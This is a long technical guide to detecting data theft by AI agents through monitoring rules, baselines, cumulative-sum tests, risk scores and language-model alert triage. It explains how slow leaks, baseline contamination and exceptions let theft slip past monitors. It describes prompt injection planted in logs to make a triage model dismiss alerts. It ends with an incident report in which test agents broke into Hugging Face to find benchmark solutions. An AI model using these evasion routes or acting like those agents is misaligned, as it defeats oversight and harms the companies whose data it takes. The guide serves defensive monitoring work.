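The upload share is the number of bytes sent divided by the total sent and received. A browsing agent that downloads 294 MB of web pages and sends 6 MB of requests has an upload share of 2%, so a day at 90% would be strange. The finance agent's job is to send files, so a high share isn't evidence of theft.

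Volume rules work better when they combine several measures. KQL Search's *Possible Data Exfiltration*, a community query, looks for an internal machine that sends more than 500 MB to the internet in an hour, with uploads making up at least 95% of the traffic. The upload requirement excludes large downloads and video calls. Microsoft describes a Sentinel detection for Amazon's S3 storage that compares volume, frequency and the number of objects with past levels for each user, service and resource. The description mentions large retrievals but lists only uploads and copies as events, so an engineer should test whether the detection catches a plain download.

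Counting both the data an agent reads and the data it sends is also useful. If the finance agent compressed the ledger before uploading it, the number of bytes sent might look ordinary, but the number of rows it read from the database would not.

### Fixed, mean and median limits

The simplest rule compares each run with a fixed number, such as the 1,000 MB limit from the first example. The next two formulas calculate the limit from past runs:

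```
mean limit   = mean + 3 × standard deviation

median limit = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD
```

The ten runs add up to 4,100 MB, so the mean is 410 MB. The squared differences from the mean add up to 1,500. Dividing by nine and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 12.9 MB. The mean limit is therefore 410 + 3 × 12.9, or about 449 MB.

The median, or middle value, is also 410 MB. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the runs' distances from that value, which here is 10 MB. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 14.8 MB, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The limit is 410 + 3 × 14.8, or about 454 MB.

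The "3" comes from the normal distribution, in which about 0.13% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. That figure applies when the limit uses the true mean and standard deviation. If the SIEM estimates both from ten runs, about 0.9% of harmless runs will exceed the limit. With 60 runs, this falls to about 0.2%, so a company should use the longer history if it has one.

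### When a theft enters the baseline

If nobody acts on the alert for the 2,000 MB upload and the SIEM always builds its baseline from the latest ten runs, the upload enters the baseline. It replaces the oldest run, one of the two at 410 MB.

| | Ten normal runs | Nine normal runs and the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 410 MB | 569 MB |
| Standard deviation | 12.9 MB | 503 MB |
| Mean limit | 449 MB | 2,078 MB |
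| Median | 410 MB | 412.5 MB |
| MAD | 10 MB | 12.5 MB |
| Median limit | 454 MB | 468 MB |

A second upload of 2,000 MB would now fall below the mean limit and raise no alert. This is baseline contamination, in which the SIEM counts an abnormal run as part of normal behaviour. The median limit barely moves, because the median depends on how the runs rank by size, not on how large the largest one is. The median limit still works when four of the ten runs are such thefts, but fails when five are.

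The mean formula also fails if the SIEM includes tonight's run among the ten runs it uses to calculate tonight's limit, because the rule can then never fire. A single extreme value raises the standard deviation along with the mean, so among *n* runs it can be at most (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations above the mean. For ten runs that is 2.85, which is less than 3 however much the agent uploads. The rule should calculate the limit from earlier runs only.

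More elaborate tools have the same problem. In Microsoft's tutorial *Detect and analyze anomalies using KQL machine learning capabilities in Azure Monitor*, a usage chart shows anomalies on 27 and 28 May that are missing from the detection function's results. Microsoft explains that the function calculates expected usage from the whole series, and recommends excluding an outlier on 15 June from the learning. The `Test_points` setting can exclude the most recent points, but according to Microsoft its default is zero, so an engineer has to remember to change it.

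When a run causes an alert, a company can also keep that run out of the baseline until an analyst clears it. This protects both formulas, but only against thefts that exceeded the limit.

The median limit causes false alarms when an agent's workload is uneven. Suppose a research agent's last ten runs were 5, 8, 10, 12, 20, 25, 40, 60, 150 and 400 MB, all harmless. The median limit is about 94 MB, so runs like the last two would trigger alerts. The mean limit is about 441 MB and would flag neither. Taking logarithms of the volumes before applying the median formula raises its limit to about 1,200 MB. That stops the false alarms and still catches a theft of 2,000 MB, but one of 1,000 MB would pass. No formula gives this agent a tight limit, because its ordinary behaviour varies so much.

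### Traffic with a daily or weekly pattern

A company's total outbound traffic rises every morning and falls every weekend. If it normally sends 50,000 MB an hour on weekdays and 5,000 MB an hour at weekends, then 12,000 MB on a Saturday is suspicious, although it would be a quiet hour on a Tuesday. Seasonal decomposition allows for this. Microsoft's *Anomaly detection and forecasting* describes a function that splits a series into a repeating pattern (seasonal), a long-term rise or fall (trend) and whatever is left over (residual):

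```
baseline = seasonal + trend

residual = actual volume − baseline
```

The function then applies Tukey's fence test to the residual to find outliers. The standard version measures how far a point lies above the 75th percentile, in multiples of the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Microsoft treats a score above 1.5 as a mild anomaly and one above 3 as a strong anomaly. By default, Microsoft says, its function uses the 10th and 90th percentiles instead.

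A Tukey score of 3 is stricter than three standard deviations. On normally distributed data, the standard version of the score puts the limit about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean. *Time Series Analysis and Anomalies Visualization*, the guide to MSTICPy, a Python library for security analysts, gives a default threshold of 3 standard deviations. An engineer who copies the 3 from one tool to the other changes the rule's sensitivity.

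Microsoft has published an example Sentinel rule that uses decomposition to detect possible exfiltration. The query totals the bytes sent to public internet addresses each hour over about 30 days, using traffic logs from Palo Alto firewalls. It flags hours with a score above 3 and ignores unusually quiet ones. It found three anomalies in the demonstration data, and Microsoft notes that a static threshold could have missed the one that occurred during a weekend dip. A second query lists the machines and destinations behind the traffic in each flagged hour.

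This rule would probably miss the finance agent's theft at a large company, because it builds one series for all the traffic that the firewalls record. An extra 2,000 MB is 4% of the traffic in an hour when the company sends 50,000 MB. An engineer could group the series by agent instead, but the finance agent's series would then be zero except for one hour each weekday night. Comparing each run's total with the median limit is simpler and works better for an agent with a single nightly job. Decomposition is more useful for agents that work around the clock and are busier at some hours than others.

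### Comparison with peers

A peer comparison calculates the limit from other identities that do the same work:

```
peer limit = median of peers' volumes
             + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD of peers' volumes
```

Suppose the company sets up a new finance agent for its Irish branch, using the same template as five existing agents. The five typically send 380, 400, 410, 430 and 450 MB a night. The median is 410 MB and the MAD is 20 MB, so the limit is about 499 MB, and the new agent has a usable baseline on its first night.

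Comparing an agent with its peers also helps explain a change in volume. If all six agents send 100 MB more on the same night, the cause is most likely something they share, such as a software update or the end of the quarter. If only one does, an analyst should look at that agent first. The shared cause could still be malicious, because someone who alters the template can change every agent built from it. A peer comparison alone would miss that, so the company should also compare each agent with its own past volumes.

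Peer groups have to be narrow. If the company grouped the finance agents with its backup agents, which send far more data, the combined limit could be high enough to hide the theft of the ledger.

### Slow leaks and the cumulative-sum test

A compromised agent could also leak a little data in every run. An extra 30 MB per run raises the average from 410 to 440 MB, still under the mean limit of 449 MB. Over 60 runs, the leak totals 1,800 MB, nearly as much as the single large upload.

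That calculation ignores the ordinary variation between runs, and the variation makes this leak easier to find. Adding 30 MB to each of the ten runs puts three of them over the limit, at 450, 455 and 460 MB. However, an analyst could easily dismiss an alert for a run 1 MB over the limit.

A leak of 13 MB per run, about one standard deviation, raises the largest of the ten runs to 443 MB, so none of them triggers an alert. The leak would total 780 MB over 60 runs.

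Factories have a similar problem when a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment and every part is still within its limits. One solution is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses from one run to the next. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter on statistical quality control, gives the formula in units of standard deviations. For the finance agent, in MB, it becomes:

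```
new total = old total + tonight's volume − 410 − 6.5

if the new total is below 0:
    set it to 0

if the new total is above 65:
    raise an alert
```

The 6.5 MB allowance for ordinary variation is half a standard deviation, because the allowance is usually set to half the change that the test should detect quickly. The 65 MB limit is about five standard deviations.

The cumulative-sum test has little advantage against a leak of 30 MB a night. If every run were exactly 410 MB without the leak, the total would grow by 23.5 MB a night and trigger the alert on the third run, at 70.5 MB. The real runs vary, but the alert still comes on the third run. The mean limit also triggers its first alert on that run, because the run is 460 MB.

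Against the 13 MB leak it does much better:

| Run | Volume including the leak | Volume minus 416.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 423 MB | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 408 MB | −8.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 443 MB | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| 4 | 418 MB | 1.5 | 28 |
| 5 | 433 MB | 16.5 | 44.5 |
| 6 | 413 MB | −3.5 | 41 |
| 7 | 428 MB | 11.5 | 52.5 |
| 8 | 438 MB | 21.5 | 74 |

The test raises an alert on the eighth run, after the agent has leaked 104 MB, although no single run came near 449 MB. The last run at which the total was zero also gives a rough date for the start of the leak, which in this example is two runs late.

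The chapter gives the average number of runs before each test raises an alert. The next table converts the chapter's changes into MB for the finance agent and multiplies them by the number of runs to estimate how much data would be lost.

| Extra per run | Runs to alert, mean limit | Loss by then | Runs to alert, cumulative sum | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 MB | 155 | 1,009 MB | 38 | 247 MB |
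| 13 MB | 44 | 571 MB | 10.4 | 135 MB |
| 26 MB | 6.3 | 164 MB | 4.0 | 104 MB |
| 39 MB | 2.0 | 78 MB | 2.6 | 100 MB |

The mean limit catches the largest leak in the table slightly faster than the cumulative sum does. The chapter notes that people often run both tests together for this reason. It also suggests a weighted average that counts recent runs most heavily. With suitable settings, this average catches a change of one standard deviation as quickly as the cumulative sum does, and larger changes slightly sooner.

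Adding the cumulative sum as a second test also adds false alarms. With these settings, it produces about one every 465 runs if it tests for both rises and falls. Testing only for rises roughly halves the rate, to about one every 930 runs. For an agent that runs once each weekday, that is only one false alarm every three and a half years, but with 500 such agents, the company would have about 140 a year.

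These figures assume that the true average is 410 MB. If it were 416.5 MB, an error that is possible when the SIEM estimates the average from only ten runs, harmless activity would trigger an alert every 38 runs on average, or about every eight weeks. The cumulative-sum test needs a longer history than the other formulas because it adds up any error in the baseline along with any leak.

The 410 MB baseline also has to stay fixed. If the SIEM recalculated it from the latest ten runs, the 13 MB leak would raise it to 423 MB within two weeks, and the running total would stop growing. An engineer should set the baseline from a period that someone has checked, and change it only when the agent's work changes.

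Leaks smaller than the allowance remain hard to find. At 5 MB per run, the average is still below 416.5, so the total does not climb steadily, but the agent would leak 300 MB in 60 runs. Ordinary variation would eventually push the total over the limit, and the analyst would have little reason to treat that alert differently from a false one. Reducing the allowance would catch smaller leaks but would also cause more false alarms.

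After an incident, the company can make the test temporarily more sensitive by starting the total at half the limit, here 32.5 MB. According to the chapter's figures, this cuts the average time to detect a change of one standard deviation from 10.4 runs to 6.35, while the average gap between false alarms falls only from 465 runs to 430. This setting makes sense when an engineer has just removed injected instructions from an agent's memory but may have missed some.

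### What unsettles an agent's baseline

An agent's behaviour can change overnight if someone edits its prompt or its vendor replaces the model, whereas clerks usually change their habits gradually. Suppose a new model starts attaching supporting invoices to the finance agent's files, which increases every run to 520 MB. With a rolling history of ten runs, the mean limit triggers one alert and then rises to 532 MB, so the next run passes. The median limit triggers alerts on four successive nights before it adapts.

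The mean limit adapts to a change in volume before anyone has confirmed that the change is harmless, while the median limit repeats an alert that an analyst may already have explained. A better approach is to record the model, prompt and tool versions with each run. The SIEM can then show any version change in the alert, and the owner can approve a new baseline. A trial run on the same input before the update goes live would also help the company estimate the new volume.

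Some workloads are uneven but predictable. If the finance agent sends 1,200 MB on the first of each month, a baseline of ordinary runs will produce a false alarm every time. Weekly decomposition does not help. Microsoft's *series_monthly_decompose_anomalies_fl()* explains that the built-in function looks for patterns of fixed length, so it fails to match peaks on a particular day of the month because months vary from 28 to 31 days. Microsoft supplies a separate function for daily series with a monthly pattern. For a single agent, a company can keep a second baseline for the monthly runs, but collecting ten of them takes ten months.

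Short-lived agents may never have a baseline. Palo Alto Networks' *Azure uncommon increase in API request sizes* (2026) describes a rule that detects unusual increases in the size of an identity's requests to Microsoft's cloud services. The rule has a 14-day activation period and a 30-day training period. Microsoft trains its Sentinel detection of excessive uploads through a company VPN on the previous 14 days. An agent created for one project and deleted within a week presumably gets no useful baseline from either. The alternatives include a peer limit or a fixed limit in the agent's original set-up. The fixed limit has the advantage that somebody has to think about how much data the agent needs.

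As with destinations, the hardest case is a compromise that began before the SIEM calculated its baseline. If a thief was already taking 200 MB a night when the company switched on the rule, the SIEM would calculate a mean of 610 MB and a limit of about 649 MB. Using the median instead of the mean would not help, because every run would include the theft.

To find theft that is already part of the baseline, the company needs an estimate that does not come from the agent's past transfers. For example, if the agent sends about 41,000 payment records a night at 10 kB each, the files should total about 410 MB. If they total 610 MB every night, the difference would need an explanation, even though no single night stands out. An engineer can do this calculation before approving the baseline and repeat it whenever the agent's task changes.

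### Large assets and bandwidth limits

Volume is the best evidence when the data worth stealing is much larger than anything the agent normally sends. The size of the data also determines how long a theft takes at a given connection speed. The sizes below are illustrative:

| Data | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer list | 5 MB | 0.4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Company ledger | 2,000 MB | 2 min 40 s | 27 minutes |
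| Weights of a large AI model | 1,000,000 MB | 22 hours | 9 days |

Analysts have time to stop a theft that takes nine days, even if their response process is slow. The customer list is so small that any bandwidth limit loose enough for normal work would let it be stolen before an analyst could respond, so small but valuable data like this needs other protection.

The AI company Anthropic uses this difference to protect its models' weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a model without the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, a low enough limit would force a thief either to take a long time or to use an unusual amount of bandwidth, which security systems could detect and block.

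Anthropic called these controls preliminary and more experimental than its other security measures. It expected to reach limits low enough to make theft before detection "very difficult" over time, which implies that it had not done so by May 2025. It gave no figure for the limits and said it would keep improving them, so they may have changed since. It also reported that setting a limit improved its detection and response by forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems, a benefit that does not depend on the exact limit.

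A bandwidth limit has to leave room for legitimate peaks, and a thief may be able to use that room. If a system has a limit of 100 Mbit/s and normally uses 60, a thief could send the weights over the spare 40 Mbit/s in about 56 hours. The company therefore still needs a baseline to detect that traffic has been at its maximum for two days.

For the finance agent, a limit on total volume per night is more useful than a limit on speed. A gateway that stopped the agent after 600 MB would let a normal 410 MB run finish but block the last 1,400 MB of the theft. The 1,200 MB month-end run would also fail unless someone had raised the limit for that night.

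## Combining the rules and controlling false alarms

A rule that works well on one agent can be almost useless across a whole company. Harmless transfers vastly outnumber thefts, so even a rule with a very low false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert) can have very low precision (the share of alerts that are real incidents).

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents and a rule checks each of them every hour, which makes 24,000 checks a day. The rule has a false positive rate of 0.1%. A real theft happens once every 100 days, and the rule catches 90% of thefts.

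```
false alerts per day = 24,000 × 0.001 = 24

true alerts per day  = 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009

precision            = 0.009 / (24 + 0.009) = 0.04%
```

Over 100 days, analysts would receive about 2,400 false alerts and probably one real alert. At 30 minutes each, the false alerts would take 12 hours of work a day.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this arithmetic to security monitoring. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. In the paper's medical example, a test is 99% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do.

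He then imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. The detection rate matters much less, since at the same false positive rate, 58% of alarms would still be real if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions.

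Similarly, if the company with 1,000 agents caught every theft instead of 90%, its precision would still be 0.04%. For half of its alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 2.7 million checks.

Checking fewer agents also helps. If only 100 of the 1,000 agents can read data worth stealing, limiting the rule to them reduces false alerts to 2.4 a day and raises precision tenfold, without missing any more of the thefts that matter. Hanley and Montelibano's rule for departing employees benefited from the same kind of restriction.

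### Requiring two rules to fire

Now suppose the company raises an alert only when two rules fire on the same check, each with the same error rates as before. If their errors were independent, the probabilities would multiply:

```
false alerts per day = 24,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.024

detection rate       = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

precision            = 0.0081 / (0.024 + 0.0081) = 25%
```

The company would get one false alert every six weeks, and a quarter of its alerts would be real.

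The transfer rules' errors are not independent, though. A legitimate export that the finance department sets up for its new auditor can set off all three rules, because the job is large, goes to a new destination and may run at a new hour.

The table shows the effect of changing how often the second rule also fires when the first raises a false alert, assuming that detection stays at 81%.

| Overlap in false alerts | False alerts per day | Precision |
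|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 0.024 | 25% |
| 1% | 0.24 | 3% |
| 10% | 2.4 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 12 | 0.07% |

If only 1% of the rules' false alarms overlap, most of the benefit of requiring both rules to fire is lost. Overlap affects detection much less. If each rule catches 90% of thefts, both will fire on 80% to 90% of thefts, depending on how much their misses overlap.

A company can measure the overlap by running both rules on three months of old logs and counting the checks on which both fire. It can reduce the overlap by pairing rules that fail for different reasons. A new-destination alert often shares a cause with a volume alert, but less often with a read of files that the agent's task doesn't require. The company can also ask owners to register new export jobs in advance, so that it can configure the SIEM to account for all three changes at once.

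Alerting only when all three transfer rules match would miss the finance agent's theft, because it happens at the agent's usual hour. Alerting when any two match would catch it.

### Ordered sequences

A sequence rule requires certain steps to happen in a certain order. For data theft, the steps might be a sensitive read, packaging and a transfer:

```
read     = the agent opens data with a "confidential" label

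package  = the same agent creates an archive or encrypted file
           within 60 minutes of the read

transfer = the same agent sends more than 100 MB outside
           within 60 minutes of the packaging

if all three happen in that order:
    raise an alert
```

The required order excludes an agent that compresses old reports in the morning and reads the ledger in the afternoon. Because the rule is so specific, it can use a much lower volume limit than a rule based on volume alone.

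But many legitimate jobs follow the same order. If the finance agent compresses its payment files before sending them, it will trigger this rule every night unless the rule also requires a new destination. The rule also fails if a step is missing, for instance when a cloud service exports a table without creating an archive, or when a log entry arrives late. A safer version makes packaging optional and raises the alert's severity when packaging occurs.

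Sequence rules are fairly new to some shared rule formats. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Sigma had no rules that correlate several events until August 2024.

### Risk scores

Risk-based alerting gives each suspicious event a number of points and raises an alert when an identity's total passes a threshold. It can therefore connect weak signals that are days apart. Suppose the threshold for the finance agent is 70 points in seven days:

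| Day | Event | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Copies data between two systems for the first time | 30 | 30 |
| Wednesday | Runs at an unusual hour | 20 | 50 |
| Friday | Sends 50 MB to a new destination | 30 | 80 |

None of these events justifies waking an analyst, but together they trigger an alert on Friday.

Bayes' theorem gives a way to choose the points. In terms of odds, it is:

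odds after an alert = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

In the company with 1,000 agents, the odds of a theft on any one check are about 1 to 2,400,000. One alert multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.001, or 900, raising them to about 1 to 2,700. A second, independent alert multiplies them by 900 again, raising them to about 1 to 3, which is the 25% probability from the earlier calculation. If an engineer sets each rule's points to the logarithm of its ratio, adding points is equivalent to multiplying the odds.

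Adding points works only when the rules provide independent evidence. The auditor's new export is a single change, but it would score points under all three transfer rules, so an engineer should cap the total from rules that often fire together. Shared accounts also inflate scores, because points from the harmless activity of ten agents add up under one name.

Security teams have reported large gains from risk scores, such as an 80% cut in alerts. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) describe *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* as the first systematic evaluation. They ranked the alerts in eight labelled datasets by five properties: how severe the rule was, how many nearby alerts there were on the same machine, how many different rules fired there, how rare the alert type was, and how irregular its timing was. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a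 randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Ranking | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Severity alone | 0.72 |
| Number of different rules within an hour | 0.87 |
| Weighted combination of all five | 0.92 |

For each dataset, the researchers used the average of the weights that worked best on the other seven, so the 0.92 is a fair estimate for unfamiliar data of the same kind. Rarity and irregularity did no better than chance by themselves. But the researchers measured the rarity and timing of alert types, not of destinations or agents' runs, so this result is little evidence of how well the new-destination and off-hours rules work.

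In the dataset with the smallest share of real alerts, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real. An analyst who read the top 10% of the combined ranking would have found 43 of them, compared with about 29 if the alerts were ranked by severity. But the top 10% is about 919 alerts, and fewer than 5% of those are real. In the company with 1,000 agents, real alerts are more than ten times rarer than in that dataset.

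Seven of the eight datasets come from test networks with simulated users. The eighth contains a simulated attack on a real company's servers, including file theft, and the combined ranking did very well on it.

Delay is a bigger problem when detecting data theft. The best version scores an alert partly by the alerts that follow it, so with a one-hour window it has to wait 30 minutes. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the mean fell to 0.75, barely above the result for ranking by severity. A company could use the slower score to order its analysts' queue and keep a separate, faster rule for large uploads to unapproved destinations.

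### What analysts do with the alerts

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, says a team starts to have alert fatigue when measures such as the false positive rate and the share of alerts nobody makes a decision on exceed what that team can tolerate.

Unread alerts reduce detection. If one analyst has six hours a day for triage and each alert takes 30 minutes, the analyst can read 12 of the 24 daily alerts. If the analyst picks them at random, a rule that flags 90% of thefts leads the analyst to only 45% of them.

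Real security operations centres, the teams that read a company's alerts, can face far larger numbers. *The Exclusion Ratchet* cites a study by Yang and colleagues of a centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% came from true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% came from attack attempts that didn't lead to a compromise. In 49% of cases, the rule correctly matched the activity it was written to detect, but the activity had a business reason. The new auditor's export belongs in this group. A record of the auditor's appointment might prevent that alert, but a more accurate byte count wouldn't.

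Analysts describe a similar picture in interviews. The same paper cites Alahmadi and colleagues, whose interviewees put false positives at close to 99%, apparently meaning the share of alerts that were false. It also cites Kokulu and colleagues, who found that managers and analysts in the same organisations contradicted each other about how their operations worked. A manager who wants to know whether anyone reads the transfer alerts should therefore check the SIEM's records of who opened them.

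Drawing on studies of power stations and paper mills, Axelsson judged that most operators would distrust a system if half of its alarms were false, a rate well below these levels. He noted that nobody had yet run such experiments in intrusion detection.

### Exceptions and the gaps they leave

Analysts often respond to a noisy rule with a suppression list, a set of circumstances in which the rule doesn't raise an alert. After three false alerts about the auditor, an analyst might exempt the finance agent from the new-destination rule. The rule would then no longer raise an alert if that agent sent data to a thief.

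Exceptions tend to stay in a rule once they are added. *The Exclusion Ratchet* examined nine years of changes to the public Sigma rules and counted 1,642 revisions that added exceptions and 304 that removed them. About 87% of the exceptions were still in force three years later. They lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered an attack technique, so maintainers don't seem to have reviewed the riskiest exceptions first.

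The paper suggests that exceptions go unreviewed because people usually review a rule when it fires, and an exception prevents the alerts that would have prompted a review. One rule in the collection exempts every program in two standard Windows folders. According to a comment beside the exception, users should replace the folders with the specific programs they run, but the exception had not been changed for three and a half years.

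These are shared rules, and a company's own lists may behave differently. The classification was also imperfect. One author checked a sample by hand and confirmed 83% of the detected additions he could judge. Errors of that size wouldn't reverse a ratio of more than five to one.

A narrow exception for the auditor might look like this:

```
do not raise a new-destination alert when:
    the agent is finance-agent
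    and the destination is the auditor's own account
    and the total for the day is below 2,500 MB
    and the date is before 1 February

approved by: head of accounts payable
reason:      year-end audit
```

The expiry date forces someone to decide whether the exception is still needed. The conditions should use details that only an administrator can set, such as an account identifier, not ones the sender can choose, such as a file name. The volume-baseline rule also stays in force, so an unusually large transfer to the auditor would still raise an alert.

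### Language models as triage tools

A language model can read an alert, search the logs and recommend whether to close the alert or pass it to an analyst. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues tested how well five models from 2025 read security logs in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026). Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios. The researchers recorded 25 on their own Windows and Linux machines and took 26 from a public DARPA dataset.

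The researchers tested the models on four tasks: judging whether an alert was a real attack, and finding data exfiltration, lateral movement (here from machine to machine) and persistence (ways for an intruder to keep access). They split each log into chunks that fitted the models' input limits, and compared the answers with labels they had checked by hand.

The table gives results for logs that the researchers had first condensed into a list of which program acted on which file or address.

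| Model | Exfiltration found, own recordings | False alarms in that task | Harmless DARPA chunks flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 3 | 12 of 145 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 of 5 | 4 | 12 of 145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 15 | 116 of 145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 8 | 115 of 145 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 5 | 1 | 24 of 145 |

The models did best overall at detecting exfiltration. In the DARPA recordings, all five models found both thefts, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did so without a false alarm. But there were only seven thefts in total, so detecting one more or one fewer would change the scores considerably. The researchers had also refined their instructions after reviewing false alarms in some of their own recordings, which may have inflated the scores on those recordings.

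When judging whether an alert was real, every model recognised all five DARPA attacks, but even the best two flagged 8% of the harmless chunks. If a model forwarded 8% of the 24 daily false alerts and never dismissed a theft, analysts would read roughly two false alerts a day. This would save them a lot of time, but precision would still be below 0.5%.

The models often reacted to suspicious names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs", and to unusual sequences or large volumes of activity. Their mistakes overlapped very little. Across the condensed logs, 350 distinct false alarms came from only one or two models each, and only 19 came from four or more. Requiring two models to agree might therefore remove more false alarms than requiring two transfer rules to agree. Anand and colleagues suggest this as a direction for research but didn't test it.

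AuditBench gives the model the relevant part of the log, which a triage tool would have to find in practice. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM and gave a model one alert at a time. The model had to choose its own searches and could not see the correct answers. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from attacks.

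The researchers tried five common ways of organising the work, all with GPT-4.1. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. When the searches returned nothing, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if the lack of records showed that the activity was harmless. Asking the model to review its own answer made the results worse. One method corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct answers into wrong ones.

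In their own design, one agent proposes a verdict and a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning. A third agent decides, and it needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to send it to an analyst. The design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

The test was easier than it appears from those numbers. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a filter that passed on every alert from those rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. None of the 225 attack alerts concerned data theft. Uetz and colleagues found that ranking the Wazuh SIEM's alerts from the same recorded scenario by severity alone scored 0.99. They argue that anyone proposing a language model for triage should first show that it beats a simple risk score.

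The finding about empty searches is still useful because a triage model will find nothing if it looks for the finance agent's upload under an old field name. The company should therefore let the model close an alert only on positive evidence, such as a matching job in the scheduler or confirmation from the owner.

### Log entries that an attacker wrote

A triage model reads text that an attacker may have written. If a supplier's message contained the prompt injection that redirected the finance agent, the agent's log may contain the same message. The triage model could then follow instructions in the log, such as one to mark the alert as harmless.

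*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) considers this risk for Sieve, a tool in which a language model writes programs to search logs. Sieve's instructions tell the model to treat sample log lines as examples of a format, not as commands. For less trusted logs, the paper suggests removing suspicious text first, having a person review each program before it runs, and repeating the analysis to check whether the results agree.

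A model told to ignore instructions in the log may still follow them. A company can limit the damage by giving the triage model read-only access and no power to change rules or exceptions. It can also require a person to close any alert involving more than a set volume of data, whatever the model recommends. The byte count and destination in the network log are safer evidence than the agent's prompts, because an attacker can't write instructions into a byte count.

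### Testing with planted transfers

The published scores come from other organisations' networks, so a company has to measure its own rules. A single dummy upload to a company-owned address can show that the pipeline works, but each kind of theft needs its own test:

| Planted test | What should raise an alert |
|---|---|
| 2,000 MB to an address the agent has never used | New-destination and volume-baseline rules |
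| 50 MB to a test account at an approved file-sharing service | New-destination rule, if it distinguishes accounts |
| 600 MB on a Saturday afternoon | Off-hours and volume-baseline rules |
| An extra 13 MB a night for three weeks | Cumulative-sum test |
| A dummy payroll table copied to the agent's working folder | Rule for new pairs of internal systems |

The company should report the detection rate for each scenario separately, because an overall rate can hide a scenario that the rules miss entirely. If the rules catch all 20 planted bulk uploads but none of five slow leaks, the overall rate is still 80%.

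Passing a few tests is also weak evidence that a rule has a high detection rate. If a rule catches all of *n* independent tests, the lowest detection rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 74% for ten tests. To show a rate of at least 90%, the rule would have to catch 29 out of 29.

Some tests should fall inside existing exceptions, to show what those exceptions hide. A company that uses a triage model should check that the model passes on the test alerts. Engineers need to remove the dummy transfers from the agents' baselines afterwards.

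### Replayed logs and the analysts' workload

Planted transfers mainly measure detection, so an engineer can estimate false alarms by replaying 90 days of stored logs through the rules. With 1,000 agents checked hourly, the replay involves 2.16 million checks, and a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 2,160 false alerts.

The replay has to use only the data the SIEM had at the time. Each baseline should use only earlier entries, and late entries should arrive as late as they originally did. Otherwise, the rules will look better than they are. Engineers can also insert simulated thefts into a copy of the logs, as Wallnau and colleagues did with records of real users.

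The replay results should include the number of alerts per analyst per day. If three analysts can each read 12 alerts a day, the company can handle 36, and that limit covers all its rules, including those unrelated to agents. The busiest day matters as much as the average, because a month-end peak can fill the queue just when the finance agent handles the most data. If the replay produces more alerts than the analysts can read, the engineer can raise a threshold, repeat the planted tests and see which thefts the rules would then miss.

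### Checking that each rule still receives data

A renamed field can break a rule between tests, so a daily check should look at the data that reaches each rule:

```
every day, for each rule:

    entries = log entries that passed the rule's filter
    blank   = share of those entries in which a field
              the rule needs is empty

    if entries is less than half the usual number
       for that day of the week
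    or blank is more than 1%:
        alert the engineers
```

The first condition detects a lost connection or a filter that no longer matches. The second detects the renamed byte field, which leaves the number of entries unchanged. Some products may fill a missing number with zero instead of leaving it blank, so for volume rules the check should also count completed transfers of zero bytes.

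## What real incidents showed

Real incidents include kinds of theft that engineers didn't think to test with planted transfers. Four questions help compare them: which signal came first, how long after the incident began it came, what the intruder took, and whether a transfer rule would have fired. The last answer is always an inference, because it depends on logs and baselines that only the companies have.

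### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the test's solutions and went looking for them.

No outsider controlled the agents, so OpenAI was dealing with agents acting outside their scope, while Hugging Face was dealing with intruders using stolen credentials. The theft therefore looked different in each company's logs. Data left Hugging Face, and some of it arrived at OpenAI.

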